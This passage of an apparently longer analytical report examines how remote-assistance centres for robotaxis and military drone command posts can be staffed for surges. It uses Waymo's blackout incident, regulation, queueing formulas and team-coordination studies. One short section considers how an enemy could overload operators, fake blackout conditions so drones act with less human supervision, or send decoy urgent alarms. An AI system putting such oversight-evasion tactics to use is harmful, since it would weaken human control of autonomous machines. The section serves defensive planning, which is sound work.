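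Dividing the agents by city would probably have made things worse in San Francisco, which would have had only its share of the 70, but it would have protected passengers elsewhere. With a worldwide queue, a blackout in California may delay help for a car in Phoenix. Waymo's filing gives no response times for other cities, so we can't tell whether that happened.

Waiting cars probably also added to the surge. A car waiting in an intersection sends no further requests, like the waiting robots in the simulation by Gao and colleagues, but it can block other cars, which may then need help too. In pictures from that evening, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis.

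To clear such a jam, agents may have to free particular cars first. Suppose car B is stuck behind car A, but B's request arrives earlier. Clearing B achieves nothing until someone also clears A. Smith argues that this kind of gridlock is hard to resolve if the company treats each car independently rather than as part of a larger system. Agents who see one car for a few seconds before moving to another are unlikely to notice that both are in the same jam. A post with a shared queue therefore needs someone to watch the whole scene, or software that groups related referrals.

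Smith also suspects that the industry has poor methods for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many, which could lengthen delays well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He called this speculation and said the cars may instead have lost their wireless links or rejected the agents' advice. Waymo's later report of a backlog fits an overloaded queue better than lost links. The company also told the hearing that it was creating a triage-type system for operational problems, which suggests that its ranking of cases needed improvement.

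### Koopman's charge and Waymo's changes

Fortune reports that Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, called Waymo's problems during the blackout an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He did not think the cars' software had failed. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

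The timeline partly supports him. Waymo kept operating for almost an hour after requests surged, by which time city dispatchers had been calling for about two hours. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause service because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations safely. Waymo also said that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Cooper conceded that "we did not perform well" in communicating with the city (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

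But suspending service doesn't clear the streets. Reports to the city peaked after the suspension, when the remaining cars still had to find somewhere to park or cross more dark intersections to get back. An earlier pause would have helped mainly by letting cars leave while agents could still answer them promptly. A command post would face the same problem if it waited until its queue was full to reduce the number of drones in the air.

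William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo, arguing that the cars could have resolved the jams if they could have proceeded without the extra check. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert so that staff can react sooner.

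Neither change adds agents. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in an emergency, but the company would not say when it would increase its capacity. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its own letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of available robotaxis, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre.

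### A wrong answer about a school bus

Having fewer human checks is less of a loss if the checks are unreliable. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one that went wrong in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

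The car had behaved correctly until it received the answer. Waymo and the other companies had assured Markey that their cars can reject unsafe advice, and his office reasonably cites this case as a reason to doubt that. His office also asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence. The lack of one is an unlikely explanation, because the agent worked in Michigan and Waymo's exception to the US licence requirement covers its staff in the Philippines.

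Someone who joins a scene for a few seconds without having followed the car might make this mistake. But the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account omits what the agent could see, how long the answer took and how busy the pool was. A poor picture or a slip of the hand could also have caused the mistake. One case is also not enough to estimate an error rate.

Assigning each agent a fixed set of cars would probably not have helped much, since nobody can follow 43 cars closely. For such short questions, it may matter more that the screen shows what happened just before the car stopped. The case is also a warning about judging agents by speed. Waymo measures both correctness and handling time, but during a surge the people running a post will be tempted to focus on handling time.

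### Rules and incidents since the blackout

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists duties to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct cars out of a closed emergency zone within two minutes. The department can also limit a company's fleet size. Since July, a separate state law has required the people who answer the hotline to have situation awareness of the vehicle in question. That is demanding for agents who don't monitor any cars until they get a call.

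Companies must now also report immobilised cars, including how long each stood still and whether several stopped at once. But according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the definition covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. It would exclude more than 96% of the stoppages in the blackout. To find out whether a remote queue is too slow, a regulator would also have to count the cars that eventually drove on.

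A bill in the state legislature would have gone further by requiring one remote assistant for every five robotaxis. Waymo would have needed 600 agents on duty with all 3,000 cars driving. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) cites research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person can best supervise five to seven automated vehicles. But they tested continuous monitoring, which Waymo's agents don't do, so their result is a poor basis for staffing a queue of short questions. The industry association opposed setting any ratio in law. When the bill went to the governor, the summary from Cortese's office no longer listed a ratio.

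Waymo's cars have blocked San Francisco traffic again since the blackout. On 4 July 2026, some ran out of charge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, a storm flooded streets, and several cars got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time, Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). This was closer to what Koopman had recommended, but it didn't prevent the jams.

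Two days later Waymo recalled its cars for a software update, partly because they had trouble at intersections where people direct traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Police directed traffic this way during the blackout, so cars that cross dark intersections more decisively and send fewer referrals to operators will also have to interpret an officer's signals.

### When someone causes the surge on purpose

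The timing of the substation fire was accidental. An enemy trying to overload Waymo's staff could attack during a shift change and create many doubtful cases at once while jamming the radio links. This need not be expensive. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

Waymo's remedies would also be riskier against an enemy. An alert that responds to a sudden rise in referrals can miss a gradual one. Having machines send fewer referrals from a marked area makes sense when the power is out, but an enemy who learns the rule could fake the conditions that trigger it and make drones act with less human supervision.

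Waymo could park its cars that evening and cancel rides, but a command post may be unable to recall its drones while a convoy depends on them. If it recalls them whenever referrals surge, an enemy can force the drones to withdraw by causing enough referrals.

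## How to staff a command post for surges

A command post that can't recall its drones in a surge has to answer the extra referrals with its current operators or bring in more. The shared post in the earlier staffing example has 20 operators. With 2-minute cases, they can answer 10 referrals a minute, and at an offered load of 16 they receive 8 a minute.

Suppose the load doubles to 32 for half an hour, so 16 referrals arrive each minute. The operators can handle only 10 a minute, so the backlog grows by 6 a minute and reaches about 180. A referral that arrives at the end of the surge waits 18 minutes. Arrivals then fall back to 8 a minute, so the backlog shrinks by only 2 a minute and takes another 90 minutes to clear.

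In general:

backlog = (arrival rate in the surge − answering rate) × length of the surge

time to clear = backlog / (answering rate − normal arrival rate)

The second formula divides by the post's spare capacity on a normal day, so a post with little to spare recovers very slowly. With 24 operators, the number four separate posts would have employed, the backlog peaks at 120 and clears in 30 minutes instead of 90. But if sharing the queue adds 12 seconds to every case, 20 operators build up a backlog of 207 and need more than three hours to clear it.

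A backlog this large requires a large fleet, or sensors that keep reporting while earlier cases wait. If each of 24 drones stops to wait for an answer, the backlog can't exceed 24, and it reaches 24 only when the whole fleet has stopped.

### Reserves and how soon they arrive

If 12 reserves join the 20 operators after 10 minutes, the post can answer all 16 referrals that arrive each minute. The backlog stops growing at 60 referrals and clears 7.5 minutes after the surge ends. The table compares this with other ways of adding people, assuming they always stay until the backlog is gone.

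| Extra operators | Largest backlog | Longest wait | Time to clear after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 18 min | 90 min |
| 4 from the start | 120 | 10 min | 30 min |
| 6 from the start | 90 | 7 min | 18 min |
| 12 after 10 minutes | 60 | 4 min | 7.5 min |
| 12 after 20 minutes | 120 | 7.5 min | 15 min |

Each minute that the 12 reserves are late adds six cases to the backlog. Six people who can start immediately therefore keep the backlog as small as 12 people who need 15 minutes to arrive.

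The reserves will probably be slower than the regular operators. If they need 15 extra seconds per case, the backlog keeps growing after they arrive and reaches 73, which is still far below 180.

A post has very little time to notice a surge before its operators are all busy. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in a companion to Daw and colleagues' paper of the same name, *Beyond safety drivers*, give an equation for how the average number of busy operators responds to a change in the arrival rate. When the load jumps from 16 to 32, that average reaches 20 after about 35 seconds.

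An alarm that reacts this fast will often go off when there is no surge. If it sounds whenever 16 referrals arrive within a minute, chance alone will set it off about once every two hours at the normal rate of 8 a minute. If the threshold is 28 within two minutes, false alarms come only about once every eight hours, but the extra minute means losing six cases in a real surge. The right setting depends on where the reserves are, because a false alarm disrupts little when they are in the next room and much more when they have to leave other important work.

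### Posts that surge together

Combining posts saves fewer operators, or none, if the same cause raises the load at all of them, because they are then all busy at the same time.

Correlation measures how closely the loads move together, from 0 (independently) to 1 (in perfect step). Let σ be the standard deviation of the load at each of n equal posts, and r the correlation between any two. The variance of the total is the sum of the n separate variances, nσ², plus a term rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of posts. Taking the square root gives:

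spread of the total load = σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

Four separate posts would need margins that add up to 4σ. When they share, the spread is 2σ if r is 0, which halves the total margin, and about 3.2σ if r is 0.5, which saves about a fifth. If r is 1, the spread is 4σ and sharing saves nothing.

In the earlier square-root example, each of the four posts had a load of 4, so σ was 2, and they needed 24 operators separately or 20 together. With a correlation of 0.5, the shared post needs 23, so combining them saves one operator instead of four. Adding more posts hardly helps, because the shared margin approaches √r times the sum of the separate margins as n grows. At r = 0.5, even a hundred posts could save only about 29% of their combined margin.

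An enemy can raise the correlation r by jamming several regions at once or sending the same decoys past many sensors. A post's logs from quiet months will therefore understate its value during an attack. An attack also raises the average load at every post, which the formula does not include.

Correlation affects shared reserves in the same way. Suppose four posts of 20 operators share 12 reserves, and each post surges 5% of the time. If the surges are independent, two or more posts surge together only 1.4% of the time, so one group of reserves is nearly always enough. If all four surge at once, each gets three reserves after 10 minutes, and its backlog reaches 150 referrals instead of 60.

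### Referrals that arrive in batches

If a jammer blocks satellite signals over a valley, all the drones there may stop within seconds of each other. Eight referrals that arrive together are harder for a post to handle than eight spread over a minute, even though the average load is the same.

Daw and colleagues worked out how to staff for such batches. In their model of remote support for driverless cars, requests arrive at random moments, and each brings many tasks at once. They proved that when the batches and the staff are both large, the number of open tasks behaves like the water level in a reservoir, rising suddenly with each batch. If handling times are exponentially distributed, the number then falls at a steady rate while all the operators are busy, and more and more slowly once some are idle. The planner needs enough capacity that the number of open tasks rarely exceeds it.

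A simplified version shows how the rule differs from square-root staffing. If referrals always arrive in batches of b, and the post has unlimited operators, the average number of busy operators is still the offered load R, but its variance is (b + 1)/2 times as large. The staffing rule becomes:

operators needed = R + β√(R(b + 1)/2)

When referrals arrive one at a time, b is 1 and this is the ordinary square-root rule. For a load of 16 and β = 1, the post needs 20 operators if referrals arrive one at a time, 23 if they arrive in groups of four and 25 if they arrive in groups of eight.

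Suppose the load doubles to 32 at a post that receives batches of four. The post needs 41 operators if batches of the same size arrive twice as often, but 44 if the batches double in size. The ordinary square-root rule would give 38 in both cases. Daw and colleagues warn that treating batches as just a higher arrival rate always leaves a post short of staff.

When batches are large, doubling the batch size doubles the required staff, so increasing the batch size brings no economies of scale. There are still some economies of scale when batches arrive more often. In the projections by Daw and colleagues, drivers in the Los Angeles area cover 2.1 times as many miles a year as those in the Minneapolis area, but Los Angeles needs only 1.8 times as many remote operators for the same batch size.

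The simplified rule misleads when batches are large and rare. For example, a load of 16 could consist of one batch of 80 referrals every ten minutes. The rule would give 42 operators, but starting on the whole batch at once requires at least 80. Daw and colleagues therefore offer such approximations only as a guide to intuition, and they distinguish between having some operators free when a batch arrives and having enough for all of it. A commander should decide which of the two the post needs.

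Batches can also cause correlation between posts. If every referral arrives in a batch of four, one for each of four posts, the correlation between any two posts' loads is exactly 0.5 under the standard handling-time assumption. The correlation formula and the batch formula then both give 23 operators for a total load of 16.

Hampshire and colleagues use a more general correction that doesn't require batches of a known size. Their example is a fallen tree that makes one driverless car request help, followed by the cars behind it. Their rule multiplies the variance in the square-root rule by *peakedness*. To define peakedness, suppose the supply of operators were unlimited, and divide the variance of the number who would be busy by the mean. It is 1 for independent single arrivals and 4 for batches of seven. A post could estimate it by replaying its logs as if every referral had found a free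 operator.

Researchers estimated how many remote drivers US cities would need at the busiest time if a tenth of vehicles were driverless. As peakedness rose from 1 to 4, the estimate rose from 102 to 122 for New York and from 14 to 20 for Rochester. Bursts added 20% to the staff in the large city and 43% in the small one, which suggests that a small command post needs proportionally more extra staff to handle surges. The totals depend on companies' reports to California in 2018 about how often their cars needed help, so the comparison between cities is more useful than either total.

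Both corrections apply to bursts around a stable average. If the average itself exceeds the operators' capacity for half an hour, the backlog formula applies instead, and the post needs reserves or fewer referrals.

### How much a command team has to talk

Extra operators help only if they add more working time than coordination takes up. Twenty people who share one queue form 190 pairs, any of which may need to settle who has which case. Four teams of five contain only 40 such pairs. Coordination time may not rise in proportion to the number of pairs, though, since most pairs may never need to talk.

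In *Communication overhead*, MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty (2004) studied a team of six carrying out a joint mission with air and sea forces. Gao and colleagues report the study's conclusion that better performance went together with less need for coordination and less frequent communication. In the MIT trial, by contrast, pairs who shared robots made fewer errors the more they talked. These findings could both be true, because talk can prevent errors but still take time, and being in trouble may lead teams to talk more.

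Butchibabu (2016) distinguishes *explicit coordination*, passing on information or resources when asked, from *implicit coordination*, anticipating what colleagues will need. Several earlier studies had linked implicit coordination to better performance. In a command post, if an operator mentions a new jammer before her neighbour's drones reach it, the neighbour doesn't have to ask about it and may have one fewer referral to handle.

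*Autonomous vs. Interdependent Structures* (Hocevar, 2000) describes a trial at the US Naval Postgraduate School that tested how command teams respond to the unexpected. Thirty-six officers in teams of six ran a simulated invasion by sea and air, and each team tried two structures. In the autonomous structure, most commanders had all the forces they needed for a planned task, and each planned task involved 1.5 commanders on average. In the interdependent structure, the forces were divided more by function, and the average was 2.3 commanders.

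Four unrehearsed tasks, such as dealing with a fishing trawler laying mines in a shipping lane, appeared during each mission. Each required two or three commanders to work together and expired after about seven and a half minutes.

| | Autonomous | Interdependent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on planned tasks | 97% | 93% |
| Accuracy on unexpected tasks | 86% | 91% |
| Time to complete an unexpected task | 303 s | 283 s |
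| Observers' rating of how well members redistributed work (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.5 |

The differences in the first three rows fit the idea that practice in coordination helps with surprises, but with only six teams, none was significant. The difference in the observers' rating was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and it suggests that people with their own area of responsibility can still help each other.

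Practice had a clearer effect than structure. Defensive tasks that required several commanders took 479 seconds in a team's first mission and 279 in its second. Hocevar's teams also knew surprises were coming, but a real post might not. The commanders in both structures had their own forces, so the trial compares two ways of dividing responsibility and doesn't test a shared queue.

### Five designs for the same post

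Suppose the post with 20 operators covers four sectors, each with an offered load of 4. If every operator had a separate queue, referrals would wait 8 minutes on average at normal load. The table shows how much of that wait each design removes. The figures exclude any extra handling time.

| Design | Mean wait at normal load | Main coordination cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 8 s | About three quarters of cases go to someone from another sector | Exact theory, but no clear gain in trials with pairs |
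| Four teams of five, each owning a sector | 66 s | Talk within the team | Queueing theory, a call centre model and, loosely, Hocevar's trial |
| Sector teams with overflow to one neighbour | 25 to 66 s | Unfamiliar machines, but only in overflow cases | Calculations for the ANWB call centres |
| Sector teams with floating reserves | 66 s until the reserves join | Briefing the reserves and keeping them in practice | Mostly arithmetic |
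| A supervisor who assigns each case to a named owner | 8 s plus the time to assign | The supervisor's own time | Indirect, from a hospital that named an owner early |

Small teams achieve 88% of the reduction in waiting that full sharing would bring, and everyone on the team can keep up with the same part of the map. Sharing among all 20 operators saves another 58 seconds per case. By the Erlang C formula, that advantage disappears if full sharing adds about 19 seconds to the average 2-minute case. Kenan and colleagues measured delays close to that limit, 17 seconds, when partners with separate displays took over each other's work.

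In *Analysis of the Impact of Team-Based Organizations in Call Center Management*, Jouini, Dallery and Nait-Abdallah (2008) modelled a call centre that divided one large pool into teams, each with its own customers. They found that better management of small teams could make up for the loss from less sharing. A command post may not see the same improvement, since its operators may already be closely managed.

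With overflow, a team opens a referral to a neighbouring team only after the referral has waited for a set time. In the ANWB example, this kept most of the benefit of sharing. The neighbour should accept a referral only if one of its operators is free. Gao and colleagues cite research in which backup behaviour did harm because the helpers neglected their own tasks, especially when the work was evenly distributed.

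The neighbour also has to know that help is needed. *Awareness and C2 Organizational Structure*, a paper on military command and control, argues that team members who know each other's workload can shift work from overloaded colleagues to those with time to spare. A display of how many open cases and free operators each team has would give them this information without any conversation.

A supervisor can give every referral a clear owner and notice when several have the same cause, but she can assign only one at a time. If each assignment takes her 5 seconds, she can assign 12 a minute, which is enough for 20 operators. When the 12 reserves arrive, the post could answer 16 a minute, but she still assigns only 12, so the backlog grows to 140 instead of stopping at 60. Software should therefore assign the routine cases, leaving the supervisor to group related ones, move people between teams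 and reassign cases that nobody has opened.

Some evidence suggests that such software helps. In Mullins and Fiore's *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, 28 military personnel completed ten simulated combat missions, some with a system that suggested when to switch tasks and allowed flexible allocation. The balance between performance and workload was better with the system. Because the system combined both functions, we can't tell how much flexible allocation contributed.

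### A normal day, a local surge and a common surge

On a normal day, all these designs keep the average wait near or below a minute, so a post can choose among them for other reasons, such as familiarity and ownership. Their waits differ more during surges.

In a local surge, the load in one sector rises from 4 to 7 for half an hour, perhaps because a convoy has entered it. The post's total load is then 19, which 20 operators can just handle. In a common surge, the load in every sector doubles, bringing the total to 32. Except where it gives an average, the table shows how long the last referral to arrive during the surge waits and how long the backlog takes to clear afterwards.

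| | Local surge | Common surge |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | Average wait of at most 1.5 min | 18 min, then 90 min to clear |
| Four sector teams | 12 min in the affected sector, then 60 min to clear | 18 min, then 90 min to clear |
| Sector teams with overflow to one neighbour | 5 min, then 15 min to clear | 18 min, then 90 min to clear |
| Sector teams with reserves after 10 minutes | 3 min, then 7 min to clear | 4 min, then 7.5 min to clear |

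Strictly separate teams cope badly with the local surge because the affected sector's five operators answer 2.5 referrals a minute while 3.5 arrive, and the 15 colleagues in the other sectors can't help even though they have time to spare. Letting referrals overflow to one neighbouring sector cuts the backlog from 30 cases to 15 and requires sending only about one in seven of the affected sector's referrals there. Overflow to two neighbours would absorb the surge almost completely. Two reserve operators in the affected sector are enough to stop the backlog from growing.

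When a surge hits every team at once, full sharing, separate teams and overflow give identical results because no operator is idle. Any extra work caused by sharing then only adds delay. If full sharing added 12 seconds to each case, the last case in the surge would wait 23 minutes and the backlog would take more than three hours to clear, compared with 18 minutes and 90 minutes for separate teams. A post that normally allows overflow should therefore suspend it once every team has a backlog. Otherwise, operators will keep taking over unfamiliar machines without reducing overall waits.

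Only the reserves shorten the average wait in a common surge, but the post can also choose who waits. If a third of referrals are urgent and operators always take those first, urgent cases hardly wait, because they need fewer than 11 of the 20 operators. The last routine case then waits about 25 minutes instead of 18. This requires a way to recognise urgent cases before an operator opens them. An enemy who knows the criteria could send false alarms that meet them.

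### Finding and training the reserves

These figures assume that 12 qualified people can reach a console within ten minutes, which may be hard to arrange. According to Halldale Group's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators*, the US Army had enough small attack drones for every squad by September 2026 but still lacked enough soldiers trained to fly them. The army was giving priority to training for places where an enemy jams or disrupts signals. Squad drone pilots do a different job from command post operators, but a post whose reserves have never worked under jamming would also lack trained people, and jamming is a likely cause of a common surge.

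Keeping 12 people idle in case of a rare half-hour surge is expensive, so a post would probably recruit its reserves from staff whose work can wait, such as planners, instructors and analysts reviewing old footage. They would need the same clearances as the regular operators, their own consoles, authority to decide at least the routine cases, and regular practice on live referrals. The teams in Hocevar's trial cut the time for some joint tasks by about 40% between their first and second missions, so the reserves' first mission shouldn't be during an attack.
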